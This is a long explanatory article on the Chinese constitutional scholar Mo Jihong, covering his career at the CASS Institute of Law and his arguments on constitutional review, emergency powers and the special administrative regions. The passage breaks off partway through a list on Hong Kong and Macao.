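# Mo Jihong: constitutional scholar and director of the Institute of Law at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences

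## Who is Mo Jihong, and how did he come to lead the Institute of Law?

Mo Jihong (莫纪宏, born May 1965) is a Chinese constitutional scholar. He has spent his career at the Institute of Law of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a state research academy in Beijing, and became the institute's director. He writes mostly about the constitution's binding force, who should check ordinary laws against it, and how far the state may go in an emergency. He has also commented on digital technology and artificial intelligence.

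Mo's office explains much of the interest in his views. The Institute of Law advises the bodies that write China's laws, so its director is well placed to know how officials read the constitution and has some chance of influencing that reading. In *憲法與進一步全面深化改革*, his keynote at Hong Kong's Constitution Day symposium on 4 December 2024, Mo introduced himself as the institute's director and a specialist in constitutional law who had also done some research on the special administrative regions, Hong Kong and Macao. In *On the Political* (2025), he argued that the political, legal and constitutional sides of the special administrative region system need a theory that connects them, and he presented this as a way of carrying out a speech that President Xi Jinping had given on 1 July 2022.

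### The institute and the legislature

The Institute of Law does research, trains graduate students and advises the government. It shares much of its staff with the law school of CASS's university (UCASS), which Mo also heads. The school opened in September 2020. According to its own profile, *法学院简介*, it has 138 teachers, 71 of them full professors, and had more than 1,100 students in September 2024. The profile also commits the school to "the correct political direction" in its teaching.

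Central authorities and government departments have commissioned more than a hundred studies from the staff, by the school's count. Staff have also helped to draft, revise or deliberate on more than 400 pieces of legislation, including the Civil Code, since China's economic reforms began in the late 1970s. A few have taught the country's leaders at study sessions of the Politburo, the Communist Party's leading body, and at legal lectures in Zhongnanhai, the leadership's compound. Other advice goes into internal reports that are never made public. According to the notes on contributors in *to the Department of International Human Rights Law*, by Mo, Liu and colleagues, central departments have adopted more than eighty such reports by Ma Jinxing, a maritime lawyer and researcher at the sister Institute of International Law.

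The figure of 400 covers any kind of participation, from writing a draft to commenting on one, by the institute's whole staff over several decades. It is good evidence that the institute has access to lawmakers, but it does not show how much of any law the institute wrote, let alone what Mo himself contributed.

Some of the institute's leaders have also held posts in the bodies it advises. According to China Vitae, an online database of Chinese officials, Xia Yong directed the institute from 2002 to 2004 and also served as deputy director of the Legislative Affairs Office of the State Council, China's cabinet. Xin Chunying was the institute's deputy director and Party secretary from 2001 to 2003. She then moved directly to the national legislature, where China Vitae lists her as a member of the Standing Committee for two terms and a deputy head of its legislative affairs body.

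Under the constitution, that legislature, the National People's Congress (NPC), is the highest organ of state power. It meets in full once a year. Its permanent body, the NPC Standing Committee, sits the rest of the year and passes most laws. Under Article 67 of the constitution, the Standing Committee also interprets the constitution and supervises its enforcement. The courts have neither role, and a Chinese judge cannot strike down a law for violating the constitution. Anyone who believes a rule is unconstitutional therefore has to persuade the legislature.

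In *理响中国·良法善治* (2026), a Legal Daily commentary for Constitution Day, Jiao Hongchang described how this now works. The Standing Committee undertook in its 2026 work report to check bills against the constitution routinely and at every stage of lawmaking. Checking continues after a rule takes effect, and Jiao gave an example from the 2025 review report. One locality would register a disabled person's motorised wheelchair only if the owner had permanent household registration there. The reviewers concluded that the rule went against the spirit of the constitution's clause on helping disabled citizens with work, daily life and education, and that it unnecessarily treated people differently. The body that issued the rule agreed to change it.

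This arrangement largely determines a constitutional scholar's audience. Unlike American constitutional lawyers, who can spend a career analysing judgments and arguing before the judges who write them, Chinese scholars have no such body of judgments to work on. They are likely to have most effect by advising on drafts, writing reports for officials and training the people who will later do the reviewing. A post at the Institute of Law therefore offers more influence than its academic rank alone would suggest.

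### From student to director

The main source for Mo's early career is Huanqiu's *莫纪宏* (2016), a short profile on the website of the state-run newspaper *Global Times*. He comes from Jingjiang in Jiangsu province and earned his law degree at Peking University in 1986. He entered the CASS graduate school the same year and completed a master's degree there in 1989 and a doctorate in 1994. His teacher was Wang Shuwen, one of the best-known constitutional scholars of the time.

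公法评论's *中国社会科学院法学研究所宪法行政法室及学者简介*, a website's copy of an old staff profile from the institute's constitutional and administrative law section, outlines Wang's career. He studied law at Sichuan University and then in Moscow, where he graduated in 1957. He became director of the Institute of Law and head of the national society of constitutional scholars. He was also a deputy to the NPC, and later a member of its Standing Committee and vice-chair of its Law Committee. From July 1993 he served on the bodies that prepared Hong Kong's return to Chinese rule, and he wrote introductions to the Basic Laws of Hong Kong and Macao, the statutes under which the two regions are governed. Mo was finishing his doctorate under Wang when the Hong Kong work began. The overlap suggests that Mo's own interest in the special administrative regions may have come from this work, but neither profile makes this clear.

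In 1993, a year before Mo received his doctorate, the institute promoted him to associate research fellow, a rank roughly equivalent to associate professor. Huanqiu calls the promotion 破格, meaning that the institute waived its normal requirements.

Mo next appears in the old staff profile as one of two deputy heads of the constitutional and administrative law section, alongside Feng Jun, an administrative lawyer. The profile is undated, but it probably comes from between July 1997, when it records Wang's Hong Kong duties as ending, and 2001, when Mo left the rank of associate research fellow that it gives him. The section had only eight researchers but was unusually involved in lawmaking. Its members had worked on more than a hundred laws and regulations, including the constitution, the two Basic Laws and the Martial Law. The only legislative work the profile lists for Mo is in disaster law.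 He advised the State Seismological Bureau on legislation and helped to draft the law on earthquakes.

The profile lists his interests in the late 1990s as constitutional litigation and the supervision of the constitution, human rights, the law of states of emergency, and the law of culture and of disasters. The list does not include digital technology. He kept to these interests in his later work. His books by then included an outline of systems of constitutional adjudication and a study of the legal limits on free expression.

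Huanqiu says Mo was a visiting scholar or researcher at the universities of Tokyo, Oslo, Lund in Sweden and Fribourg in Switzerland, and at the City University of Hong Kong, but gives no dates. The staff profile also lists the Tokyo visit and one to the Norwegian Institute of Human Rights, so both took place before 2001.

In 2001 Mo became a research fellow, the equivalent of a full professor. In 2004 he qualified to supervise doctoral students, and the China Law Society, the official national association of the legal profession and legal scholars, named him one of the country's ten outstanding young jurists in the award's fourth round. The title is a distinction, but less rare among his colleagues than elsewhere. UCASS Law School says eleven of its staff hold it. In 2005 he was listed among the "eminent jurists of contemporary China".

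Fewer sources cover his years in management. *Constitutional Basis for Building Rule of Law China* identifies him as the institute's deputy director. The book explains Xi Jinping's programme for the rule of law (法治), which in official usage means governing by law under Communist Party leadership. It discusses a Party decision of November 2013, so it dates from that month or later. Huanqiu still described him as deputy director in December 2016. Neither source gives the year he took up the post.

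The year Mo became director is also uncertain. The new law school's first dean in 2020 was Chen Su, whom a UCASS Law School page describes as director of the institute at the time. The same page, which gives student numbers for September 2024, lists Mo as both director and dean. He must have succeeded Chen in both posts after September 2020, and he was certainly director by 4 December 2024, when he introduced himself by that title in a speech in Hong Kong. That speech is the latest dated evidence that he held the post, and whether he still holds it in December 2026 is unconfirmed.

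The profiles give no reason for the academy's choice of Mo, but they show that he had been at CASS since he was 21, had helped run first a section and then the institute, and worked in the field described in the staff profile as the section's traditional strength. Promotion from within also had a precedent, since Xia Yong had been deputy director for four years before he took over in 2002. By the time Mo became director, he was probably also a member of the CASS Academic Divisions, the academy's highest scholarly rank, or close to becoming one. By UCASS Law School's count, only eight people on its staff have ever been elected to that rank.

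He has continued to publish while in charge. Mo (2024), *论宪法效力在中国自主的宪法学知识体系中的基础性建构作用*, is a long article on the binding force of the constitution. In it, he listed both the law school and the institute as his affiliations and acknowledged grants from the Ministry of Education and from CASS's programme for think-tank research. Mo (2025), in *The Law on Foreign Relations of the People's Republic of China*, presented his work on constitutional review to English-language readers.

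### Posts in learned societies

Alongside these jobs, Mo has held office in several associations of legal scholars. Most of the evidence shows only that he held a post at a particular time, so the dates below are when a source records him in the post, not when his terms began or ended.

| Association | Mo's post | Date of the evidence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional law society of the China Law Society | Deputy secretary-general | Between 1997 and 2001 | 公法评论 |
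| China Constitutional Law Research Association | Executive vice-president | December 2016 | Huanqiu |
| International Association of Constitutional Law | Vice-president | December 2016 | Huanqiu |
| International Association of Constitutional Law | Honorary president for life | About September 2024 | UCASS Law School |
| Legislation research society of the Beijing Law Society | President | December 2016 | Huanqiu |
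| Lawyers' law research society of the China Law Society | Vice-president | December 2016 | Huanqiu |

The first two rows are related because the China Constitutional Law Research Association succeeded an earlier society of constitutional scholars within the China Law Society. Wang Shuwen, Mo's teacher, headed the earlier society while Mo was its deputy secretary-general. Mo thus moved from an administrative post under Wang to the second tier of the leadership.

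The International Association of Constitutional Law is a non-governmental body, founded in 1981, where constitutional scholars from different countries meet and exchange work. China has had a place in its leadership since 1983, when the association's first world congress in Belgrade elected the jurist Zhang Youyu to the executive. Zhang had supervised doctoral students in the section where Mo later worked, so Mo was continuing something of an institute tradition. A lifelong honorary presidency is a mark of esteem and need not involve running the association. UCASS Law School cites it as a contribution to "making China's voice heard in the international community".

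The national legislation research society, a sister body to the Beijing society that Mo led, shows most clearly what such societies do. More than 500 people from legislative offices, universities and research institutes attended its annual meeting in Shanghai in November 2026, according to Legal Daily's *中国法学会立法学研究会第四次会员大会暨2026年学术年会在上海开幕* (2026). The society discusses difficult points in national and local legislation and publishes bulletins meant to turn academic research into something lawmakers can use. Its president, Xu Anbiao, sits on the NPC's Constitution and Law Committee.

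An officer of such a society meets the people who draft laws, and can help decide which problems the field discusses and whose papers get a hearing. But the societies also convey official priorities to scholars, at least as reliably as they convey scholars' ideas to officials. At the Shanghai meeting, Wang Zhenjiang, a vice-president of the China Law Society, told the members to uphold political leadership and to tie their work to the Party's latest plenum and the new five-year plan.

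Mo's posts are also not exceptional for someone at his institute. By UCASS Law School's count, its staff have filled 45 positions as president, vice-president or secretary-general of national associations since 2016. None of these offices carries a vote on legislation. Wang Shuwen had such a vote through his seat on the NPC Standing Committee, but Huanqiu's list of Mo's posts in 2016 includes no seat in any legislature.

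## What does he argue about constitutional review?

The preamble to China's constitution gives it "supreme legal authority", but the courts do not enforce it. In *The Constitutional Law of the People's Republic of China and Its Development* (2009), Mo describes two replies from the Supreme People's Court to lower courts. In 1955 the court advised them against citing the constitution as grounds for convicting or sentencing anyone. In 1986 it listed the rules that a judgment could cite and left the constitution out. Mo's work on constitutional review (合宪性审查), the checking of laws, regulations and other official rules against the constitution, is largely about how a constitution that courts do not enforce can still bind the state.

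His teacher, Wang Shuwen, took up the question while China was preparing its present constitution, when some people held that violating the constitution was not really illegal. Wang answered in *论宪法的最高法律效力* (1981) that the constitution is law, with the same binding and coercive force as other law but a higher rank. Zhang Xiang, in *“合宪性审查时代”的宪法学* (2019), calls this a commonplace today but a bold declaration at the time. The question of who would act on it remained open. About 170 countries provide for constitutional review, in seven broad models, according to figures Wang Kai cites in *合宪性审查的百年历程与未来展望* (2022). In China, the legislature is responsible for this review.

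### How a rule comes under review

Zhang Xiang calls the checking of bills the front end of review and the checking of rules already in force the back end. The NPC's Constitution and Law Committee is mainly responsible for the front end. It dates from 2018, when the NPC renamed its Law Committee and the Standing Committee gave it constitutional duties. A Constitution Office, set up the same year inside the Legislative Affairs Commission, does the staff work. In one early case, the committee considered whether the Standing Committee could constitutionally revise the organic law of the courts, which the full NPC had passed, and concluded that it could.

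Back-end review covers State Council regulations, local regulations and similar rules. The bodies that issue them must file them with the Standing Committee, whose staff can examine them on their own initiative, as part of a campaign on one subject, or on request.

The Legislation Law of 2000, which Mo quotes, divided those who could ask for review into two groups. The State Council, the Central Military Commission, the Supreme People's Court, the Supreme People's Procuratorate and the standing committees of provincial congresses could submit a "request", which the staff had to refer to a specialist committee. Everyone else, including companies and citizens, could submit a "suggestion". The staff had to study it but referred it further only "when necessary", so a citizen could not force a decision.

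If the reviewers find a conflict, they can ask the issuing body to change the rule, as happened with the wheelchair registration rule. The Standing Committee can also annul a regulation. In practice the process is consultative, and Zhang Xiang sees this in the official vocabulary too. Since the 2017 Party congress, officials have spoken of review for "constitutionality" rather than "unconstitutionality", partly to distance the system from Western judicial review and partly because the newer term sounds less confrontational.

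For years outsiders could see little of this work. In 2012 a senior NPC official, Qiao Xiaoyang, compared it to a swimming duck, whose feet move unseen under the water. The Standing Committee heard its first report on the back-end work only in December 2017. As Zhang Xiang points out, few of the cases in that report directly concerned the constitution. Most were about conflicts with ordinary laws.

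According to Mo, the NPC's 2023 revision of the Legislation Law made the Standing Committee's power of review the core of the system. It also allowed reviewers to rely on the constitution's principles and spirit as well as its individual provisions, so a rule can fail review without contradicting any single provision. At the end of 2023, the Standing Committee adopted a separate decision on the filing and review of rules. Lin Yan, in *备案审查的制度变迁及其原因* (2024), takes that decision as a sign that the system is maturing, but still wants a more workable annulment procedure, more capable reviewers and better-argued conclusions.

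### Early theory and the court reply of 2001

Mo's early work was more abstract. In June 1996 he published a newspaper article on what a constitution regulates, which Zhang Shaoyu summarised in *宪法学研究述评* (1997), a survey of the previous year's scholarship. Common answers were the relationship between state power and citizens' rights, and the country's fundamental system and tasks. Mo thought that real constitutional life went well beyond both. He proposed that constitutions govern "basic and important" social relations. The basic ones are those between the main actors in society, namely the state, the government, organisations and individuals. On this view, institutions such as legislatures are the product of constitutional regulation rather than its object.

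The proposal widens the constitution's reach to include relations between organisations and individuals. It is less clear about where that reach ends, because "important" could cover almost anything, and it doesn't say who should decide. Zhang Shaoyu thought the whole field had this problem. He wrote that China still had no constitutional cases, so scholars risked empty talk.

Mo had moved closer to the question of enforcement by 2001, when he published a book, *现代宪法的逻辑基础* ("The Logical Foundations of Modern Constitutions"), and an article on constitutional principles. He argued in the article that the purpose of a constitution is to oppose privilege, whether as special powers, special rights or special influence. He saw popular sovereignty and the supremacy of the constitution as means to that end. His supporting principles, which serve the same end, included a final remedy in the courts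 for violations of human rights.

The courts seemed to move in this direction the same year. Qi Yuling had won a place at the Jining Business School, but another woman, Chen Xiaoqi, used false documents to enrol in Qi's name. Qi later found out and sued. In a reply published on 13 August 2001, the Supreme People's Court said that Chen had violated Qi's right to education under Article 46 of the constitution and was liable for damages. Some scholars compared the reply to *Marbury v. Madison*, the 1803 case in which the US Supreme Court claimed the power to strike down laws.

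The comparison overstated what the Chinese court had done. The court had used a constitutional right to settle a dispute between two private people, but it had not struck anything down. Even so, the reply raised the question of whether courts could apply the constitution at all, and Mo's section of the institute and a county court held a seminar on it in Beijing that September.

In *宪法学研究述评* (2002), their survey of the year's research, Zhang Shaoyu and Mo recorded the debate over the reply. Some participants saw it as a milestone that made the constitution a legal basis for judgments, but the great majority disagreed. They doubted that the Supreme People's Court could issue interpretations on constitutional questions under the people's congress system, and regarded the dispute as an ordinary civil case that did not call for the constitution. Others wanted to study further the questions it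 raised, such as whether constitutional rights bind private individuals and how the legislature and the courts should divide constitutional cases.

The two authors did not take either side. They attributed the disagreement to a lack of basic research, above all on how the constitution relates to other laws, and urged colleagues to use the reply as an occasion to do that research.

The Supreme People's Court withdrew the reply in December 2008 along with 26 other interpretations and opinions. The only reason it gave was that the reply was no longer applied. Zhang Xiang argues that the court also withdrew it because it could not show that the reply was within its powers, since only the Standing Committee may interpret the constitution.

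### The obstacles Mo saw in 2009

Mo gave his bluntest account of the problem the following year in the *Columbia Journal of Asian Law*. He argued that the constitution contradicts itself about who holds power, and that China could not build a working system of review until it resolved the contradictions.

The most basic of them concerns the NPC, which amends the constitution by a two-thirds vote and passes laws by a simple majority. Mo reasoned that if one body controls both texts, its laws cannot in practice contravene the constitution, and he wrote that "unconstitutionality is a logical impossibility."

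That is too strong as logic. A legislature can have enough votes to pass a law but not to amend the constitution, so the two can conflict. Mo himself insisted that the two-thirds requirement for amendments must mean something. It is much harder to dismiss his practical point that the body that caused a conflict also has to recognise it.

He found a second contradiction between the NPC and its Standing Committee. The Standing Committee is subordinate to the full NPC, yet the constitution appears to give it some powers of its own. In 2007 it passed a law allowing lawyers to meet their clients without prior approval. The Criminal Procedure Law, which the full NPC passed in 1996, did not allow this. When lawyers tried to use their new right, judicial agencies turned them away and cited the older law. Both laws were valid, and officials had no agreed way to choose between them.

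A third difficulty concerned the State Council, which Article 89 allows to make regulations "in accordance with the Constitution" and the laws. If the constitution itself is a source of this power, the State Council might claim that it can regulate without the legislature's authority. Mo thought something like this already happened. Most tax obligations, for instance, came from State Council regulations, although he believed the people's representatives should impose them. He also objected that the Central Military Commission issued military regulations with no clear basis in the constitution.

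As remedies, Mo proposed that provincial congresses approve constitutional amendments jointly with the NPC, that the NPC be able to overturn its Standing Committee's laws, and that the phrase about acting "in accordance with the Constitution" be removed from Article 89. He also wanted the NPC and its Standing Committee to set up agencies to supervise the constitution's implementation. The committee and office created in 2018 come close to this last proposal, but NPC deputies had also been asking for a specialised body since the 1980s.

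Mo proposed a compromise in which courts would apply constitutional provisions without interpreting them. A judge could cite a clear provision alongside an ordinary law, but if the provision was vague, the court would have to ask the Standing Committee what it meant. Mo pointed to three defamation and dignity cases in which local courts had already cited the constitution in this way.

It is difficult to apply a provision without interpreting it, because deciding that it clearly covers a case is already a way of interpreting it. But the compromise would let courts hear constitutional arguments without challenging the Standing Committee's monopoly on interpretation. Mo also wanted the courts to serve the larger purpose of "preventing representative democracy from devolving into autocracy".

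### What "constitutional effect" means

Fifteen years later, in a 2024 paper on constitutional effect (宪法效力), Mo returned to the subject by asking whom the constitution binds and on what matters. He acknowledges that a constitution can have political as well as legal force, but treats only legal force as the substance of the concept, as his teacher did.

He divides legal effect in three ways:

- **By person:** whom the constitution binds. A citizen living abroad is an obvious test.
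- **By time:** when it binds. A new amendment, for example, raises the question of what happens to older laws that do not fit it.
- **By place:** where it binds. Hong Kong and Macao, with their separate Basic Laws, are the difficult cases.

The constitution also has what he calls normative effect, which means it limits the validity and content of ordinary laws. Constitutional review depends on this effect. Han Dayuan's paper on Macao, *憲法在澳門特別行政區的效力問題*, uses a simpler scheme in which constitutional effect is supreme and direct and extends over persons and territory. Mo's scheme explicitly includes time and indirect effect.

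The Qi Yuling case can illustrate the difference between direct and indirect effect. When the Supreme People's Court relied on Article 46 to hold Chen liable, it applied the constitution directly to a dispute. If the court had relied on civil law and interpreted it in light of the right to education, the effect would have been indirect.

Chinese courts now have more room for the second approach. The Supreme People's Court's 2016 rules for drafting judgments forbid judges to cite the constitution as the basis for a civil ruling but let them discuss its principles and spirit in their reasoning. Judges do not always keep to this distinction. Zhang Xiang refers to Feng Jianpeng's study of 135 judgments, some of which cited constitutional provisions as grounds for the decision.

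### Treaties as a test

Mo made his most optimistic case for review in *《对外关系法》与合宪性审查制度的新发展* (2024), which appeared in English the following year. The paper discusses one sentence in Article 30 of the June 2023 Foreign Relations Law, under which treaties that China concludes or joins may not contravene the constitution.

No earlier Chinese statute had settled how the two rank. The legislature's Constitution Office made the same point in *关于对外关系法草案合宪性涉宪性问题的研究意见* (2023), its opinion on the draft Foreign Relations Law. The office found no constitutional problem with the bill, and its opinion is itself an example of front-end review.

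Mo concludes that constitutional review now covers more, because treaties must also conform to the constitution. He also concludes that review has firmer standards, because the constitution's provisions, principles and spirit can all serve as "definitive standards". Together, he argues, these changes establish the supremacy of the constitution within the system of statutory rules.

Suppose China signed a policing treaty that allowed another country's officers to open private letters inside China. Article 40 of the constitution protects the privacy of correspondence and lets only China's own police and procurators inspect it, under legal procedures. The argument works well in this case because the treaty would conflict with a specific provision, and under Article 30 the constitution prevails. If reviewers noticed the conflict before ratification, the Standing Committee could refuse to ratify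 the treaty or insist on a change.

Reviewing a treaty for conflicts with the constitution is most useful before ratification. The Standing Committee can annul a local regulation, but it cannot annul another country's rights under a treaty, and international law does not normally accept a state's own constitution as an excuse for breaching one. If a conflict were found after the treaty took effect, China would have to choose between breaching the treaty and renegotiating it, even if domestic law clearly ranked the constitution above treaties.

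The claim about firmer standards is more doubtful. A treaty might, for example, set up a jointly run hospital open only to people with local household registration. No provision of the constitution deals with hospital admissions, so reviewers would have to argue from the constitution's principles or spirit. Mo explains in *宪法相关规定直接实施工作机制的法理内涵与实践展开* (2024) that principles can be drawn from the constitution's text, while finding its spirit means looking beyond the text, and that both require interpretation. This gives reviewers a broader standard, but it doesn't seem more definite unless they publish their reasoning and follow it in later cases.

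Chen Yushan's *法律案合宪性审查的程序、事项与方法* proposes a more concrete way to review bills. Reviewers would concentrate on the clauses most likely to cause trouble and test whether each one relies on a vague appeal to the public interest, whether it treats people equally, and whether its restriction is proportionate. Tests like these would give Mo's principles more of the firmness he says they have.

The treaty papers also differ in emphasis from his earlier work. In 2009 Mo wrote that constitutional supremacy could not be said to exist in China, and he hoped that human rights treaties would help give content to the rights in the constitution. In the later papers he takes supremacy to have been established by statute, the Foreign Relations Law, and treats treaties mainly as something for the constitution to control. The positions are compatible, since a treaty can inform how people interpret a constitution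 that outranks it. But the Standing Committee passed the law and can amend it, so the law does not remove the obstacle that worried him most in 2009.

### Can a legislature check itself?

Others had made the basic objection before Mo. According to Zhang Shaoyu, Luo Zhengde argued in 1996 that when a legislature supervises its own laws, there is effectively no supervision. Luo added that the NPC and its Standing Committee meet in short, crowded sessions and have no time to examine constitutional complaints one by one. He wanted a separate commission outside the NPC.

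Li Zhongxia, in *合宪性审查制度的中国道路与功能展开* (2019), defends review by the legislature without denying the paradox. He argues that the NPC makes laws as a legislature but reviews them as the highest organ of state power. His more practical argument is that a law may be constitutional when the NPC passes it and become unconstitutional as society changes, so a legislature can find fault with an old law without admitting that it was wrong to pass it.

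The argument from time is the better of the two. It gives the legislature a reason to reconsider a law without losing face, but it doesn't cover a law that was unconstitutional when it passed. Under the distinction between two roles, the same people act in a different capacity but still have the same interest in the outcome.

Li's idea of review is also more political than Mo's was in 2009. Li would use review both to confirm that the Party's decisions have properly become the will of the state and to keep those decisions within constitutional limits. One procedure may not be able to do both, because the task of confirming decisions gives reviewers a reason to approve ones they should question.

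Zhang Xiang is less interested in redesigning institutions. With the 2018 reforms in place, he sees no point in proposing another basic structure for now, and would rather scholars supply the constitutional reasoning lawmakers need while drafting. He tried this himself when a draft of the Cybersecurity Law in effect authorised network operators to inspect users' communications. He and several colleagues objected, and the final text replaced "discover" with "know", which made it less likely that companies would have to search those communications. He calls the result a partial success.

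The objection's force depends on the rule under review. It is weak for local regulations, because the Standing Committee did not write them. Self-review of bills can achieve something if the criticism comes early enough, as the cybersecurity example suggests. Review is weakest for national laws already in force. Li pointed out that, under the Legislation Law as it stood in 2019, the procedure for requests and suggestions covered regulations but not laws, and the Standing Committee had no stated power to annul a law made by the full NPC.

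Mo gave his fullest response to this weakness in 2009, when he proposed involving other institutions. Li proposes something similar, in which a court could suspend a case if it suspected that a law was unconstitutional. The Supreme People's Court would decide whether to pass the question on, much as France's highest courts have done since a 2008 reform, and the Standing Committee would answer it. Li would have the Standing Committee answer questions about whether its own laws are valid, as well as the questions about the constitution's meaning that Mo wanted to send it.

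## What does he argue about emergency powers and the rule of law?

The NPC Standing Committee, which has the final say on what the constitution means, also decides whether China enters a state of emergency (紧急状态). During a state of emergency, the state gains extra legal powers and may restrict rights more than usual. Mo has long been interested in emergency law, which is a hard test for his view that the constitution binds the state, because officials have their best reasons for setting legal limits aside during a crisis.

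### Extra powers under law

Few lawyers deny that a government facing a war or an epidemic needs powers it would not normally have, but they disagree about who should decide that a crisis has begun, what the government may then do, and when it must stop. Chen Chunlong (1993), in *论非常时期的依法行政*, described an early answer from the Roman Republic, where the Senate could have a dictator appointed to take over the powers normally divided between two consuls. The dictator's power was unlimited, but his term could not exceed six months. Chen argued that modern emergency measures may be harsher than ordinary ones, but officials must still act according to law.

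In *紧急状态与行政法治*, Jiang Bixin (2004) agreed that law must govern both the creation and the use of emergency power. He thought a country shows whether it takes the rule of law seriously by how it balances ending a crisis quickly against protecting basic rights.

Later scholars disagreed about how far law can do this. Bin (2021), in *Observation on Emergency Power by the Theory of Systems*, separated the routine part of an emergency from the part in which officials must use judgement. He argued that familiar legal limits such as proportionality and fair procedure cannot bind officials absolutely there, and that their experience, their sense of political responsibility and the public's trust matter more. Gan (2024), in *How the Rule of Law is Still Possible*, was more optimistic. He argued that the purpose of an emergency power also limits it, and looked for further limits in past decisions that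 had worked and in later approval by the people and their representatives.

Mo relies more on the constitution's text. In his 2024 article on implementing the constitution directly, he treats "suspending" the constitution during an emergency as a way of not implementing it, but treats an authorised body's declaration of an emergency under the constitution's own clauses as implementing it. This settles who may declare an emergency, but not Bin's harder question of what can restrain officials afterwards.

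### From martial law to the Emergency Response Law

The 1982 constitution originally provided only for martial law. Lex-Atlas' *China's Legal Response to Covid-19* explains that the Standing Committee could impose it on the whole country or a province, and the State Council on part of a province. The Martial Law of 1996 regulated the use of this power. Mo's section at the institute worked on that law, but its old staff profile does not mention Mo himself working on it.

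The SARS outbreak of 2003 showed how narrow the martial law power was. Cai Dingjian, a law professor in Beijing, told China Daily (2004) that martial law usually involves military measures, while an emergency normally calls only for administrative ones. China had separate laws for floods, earthquakes and national defence, but no general emergency law. In March 2004, China Daily reported that another specialist, from Suzhou University, hoped a constitutional amendment would help prevent the poor flow of information that had hampered the early response to SARS.

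The NPC adopted the amendment the same month, replacing "martial law" with "state of emergency" in three articles. The Standing Committee now decides on an emergency for the whole country or for individual provinces, and the State Council decides for parts of a province. The president announces emergencies that the NPC or its Standing Committee has decided on. According to 陳 (2005), in *2004年修憲與中國憲政前景*, the change was one of fourteen, more than in any earlier revision of the 1982 constitution.

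Another of the fourteen changes added the sentence "the state respects and protects human rights". Mo regards it as a constitutional principle of the same standing as socialism, democracy and the rule of law. His reading matters in an emergency because the emergency clauses do not list any rights that the state must leave intact, so a constitutional challenge to an emergency measure would probably have to start from general provisions like this one.

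Mo wrote a four-page article on the 2004 amendment that same year, *Significance of Imperative State Entering the Constitutional Law*. "Imperative state" is an odd translation of "state of emergency". His position is clearer in his 2024 article, written after two decades of experience with the new clauses.

The government first drafted a "State of Emergency" law to put the amendment into practice. By June 2006 the bill had become the Emergency Response Law, according to *NPCSC to Examine a Draft Emergency Response Law in June* (2006), a report by the CECC, a US congressional commission on China. The draft covered natural disasters, industrial accidents, health emergencies and public order crises. China had some 5.6 million "emergency incidents" in 2004, so the law would mostly apply to everyday crises far less serious than a constitutional emergency. The Standing Committee passed the law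 in 2007.

The new title reflected a real change in the bill. *On Reformulating China's Legal System of Emergency State* (2020), a paper from the China University of Political Science and Law, argues that this change left the constitution's emergency clauses without a statute to support them. It proposes splitting the 2007 law into one law for emergency management and another for states of emergency. The second would make it easier to declare a state of emergency. Even if this gives the government more power, a declaration also tells everyone that the normal legal order has changed. Without one, citizens may face severe restrictions without knowing which rules apply.

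### A power nobody has used

Mo wrote in 2024 that no authority had ever declared a state of emergency under the 2004 clauses. China therefore went through the COVID-19 pandemic without one.

NPC Observer's *"State of Emergency" and Enforcement of China's "Zero-Covid" Policy* (2022) examines a practical problem this caused. Article 50 of the law on minor public order offences allowed the police to punish people who disobeyed government orders issued in a "state of emergency". Lawyers disagreed about whether the article required a formal declaration or a local outbreak was enough. NPC Observer found strong evidence that it required a declaration, including the fact that the clause first appeared in a bill in October 2004, a few months after the constitutional amendment. On that reading, the police could not use Article 50 against people who broke local COVID rules, because nobody had declared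 an emergency.

Declaring an emergency would not have solved every problem. Pils (2020), a critic of the official response, wrote that the Party had used its concentrated power against the virus and also against domestic critics, including medical professionals, journalists and a professor of constitutional law. Rules on who may declare an emergency do little to protect such people unless they also limit what officials may do once it begins.

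The pandemic sped up the revision of the 2007 Emergency Response Law. Government departments usually draft a bill before the legislature sees it, but this time an NPC special commission worked with the emergency and justice ministries from the start, according to Caixin's *China Mulls Post-Pandemic Changes to Decade-Old Emergency Response Law* (2020). The Standing Committee adopted the revision in 2024.

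Mo's article focuses on Article 103 of the revised law, which applies when an exceptionally serious incident poses a major threat and ordinary emergency measures cannot control the harm. The Standing Committee or the State Council may then decide on a state of emergency, using the powers and procedures in "the constitution and other relevant laws". Mo concludes that both bodies can apply the constitution's emergency clauses directly, but he wants the state to specify the conditions and procedures for doing so.

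Direct implementation gives the State Council authority to act, but only more detailed rules would control how it acts. If a chemical leak threatened half a province, the State Council would have the power to declare an emergency there. However, the constitution requires it to decide "in accordance with the law", Article 103 refers it back to the constitution and other laws, and China has never passed the general emergency law that it planned after SARS. The emergency clauses do not set a maximum length for an emergency or specify which restrictions are prohibited.

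### Party policy in constitutional terms

Mo asks for clearer emergency rules in a commentary on Xi Jinping. In December 2022, for the constitution's fortieth anniversary, Xi called for better ways of directly implementing its "relevant provisions". Mo takes this to mean those on emergencies, special administrative regions, national reunification and national security. He says direct implementation requires an authorised body, a basis in the constitution, interpretation of that basis, proper procedure, and review to correct mistakes.

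He had used a similar method in *Constitutional Basis for Building Rule of Law China*, which explains the Party's programme after 2012 through constitutional theory. Much of the book is about pairs of official phrases, such as governing by law and governing by the constitution, or exercising power under the law and exercising it under the constitution. The difference matters because an official can follow a statute that violates the constitution. Mo argues that the rule of law will produce lasting results only if it rests on implementing the constitution, which for him includes protecting human rights through the courts and improving the procedures of the people's congresses.

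The book turns a political programme into a set of legal tasks. It leaves open the harder question of what happens if the constitution and the Party's wishes conflict.

In the 2024 article, Mo cites the constitution's preamble, which requires all political parties to treat the constitution as their basic standard of conduct. He also accepts that the Party leads constitutional work, and quotes Li Zhanshu, a former chairman of the Standing Committee, who called Party leadership the constitution's fundamental political principle. In Mo's scheme, a central Party commission coordinates the work and the Standing Committee carries it out. If the constitution has to be reconciled with ordinary laws, the Party's internal rules or military regulations, the Party group inside the Standing Committee would take charge and report to the Party's central leadership.

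The constitution therefore formally binds the Party, but the Party directs the people who would enforce it. Mo does set one limit by holding that only bodies and people the constitution mentions can implement it directly, and it does not mention the Party commission. The commission could shape a decision to declare an emergency, but a state body would have to make it. This requirement would keep the decision in a public legal form, but it would not help anyone whose complaint was about the central leadership.

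Treating Party leadership as the constitution's fundamental principle carries a further risk. Reviewers could use that principle to fault a rule for giving the Party too small a role. Constitutional review would then strengthen the Party's control, regardless of its effect on citizens' rights.

### Hong Kong and Macao

Mo applies his ideas about politics and law to the special administrative regions in *On the Political, Legal, and Constitutional Legitimacy of the System Construction* (2025). He distinguishes three kinds of legitimacy:

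- **Political legitimacy** explains why the regions exist: to carry out "One Country, Two Systems" and bring about peaceful reunification.
- **Legal legitimacy** comes from the rules that make the system work, above all the Basic Laws of Hong Kong and Macao.
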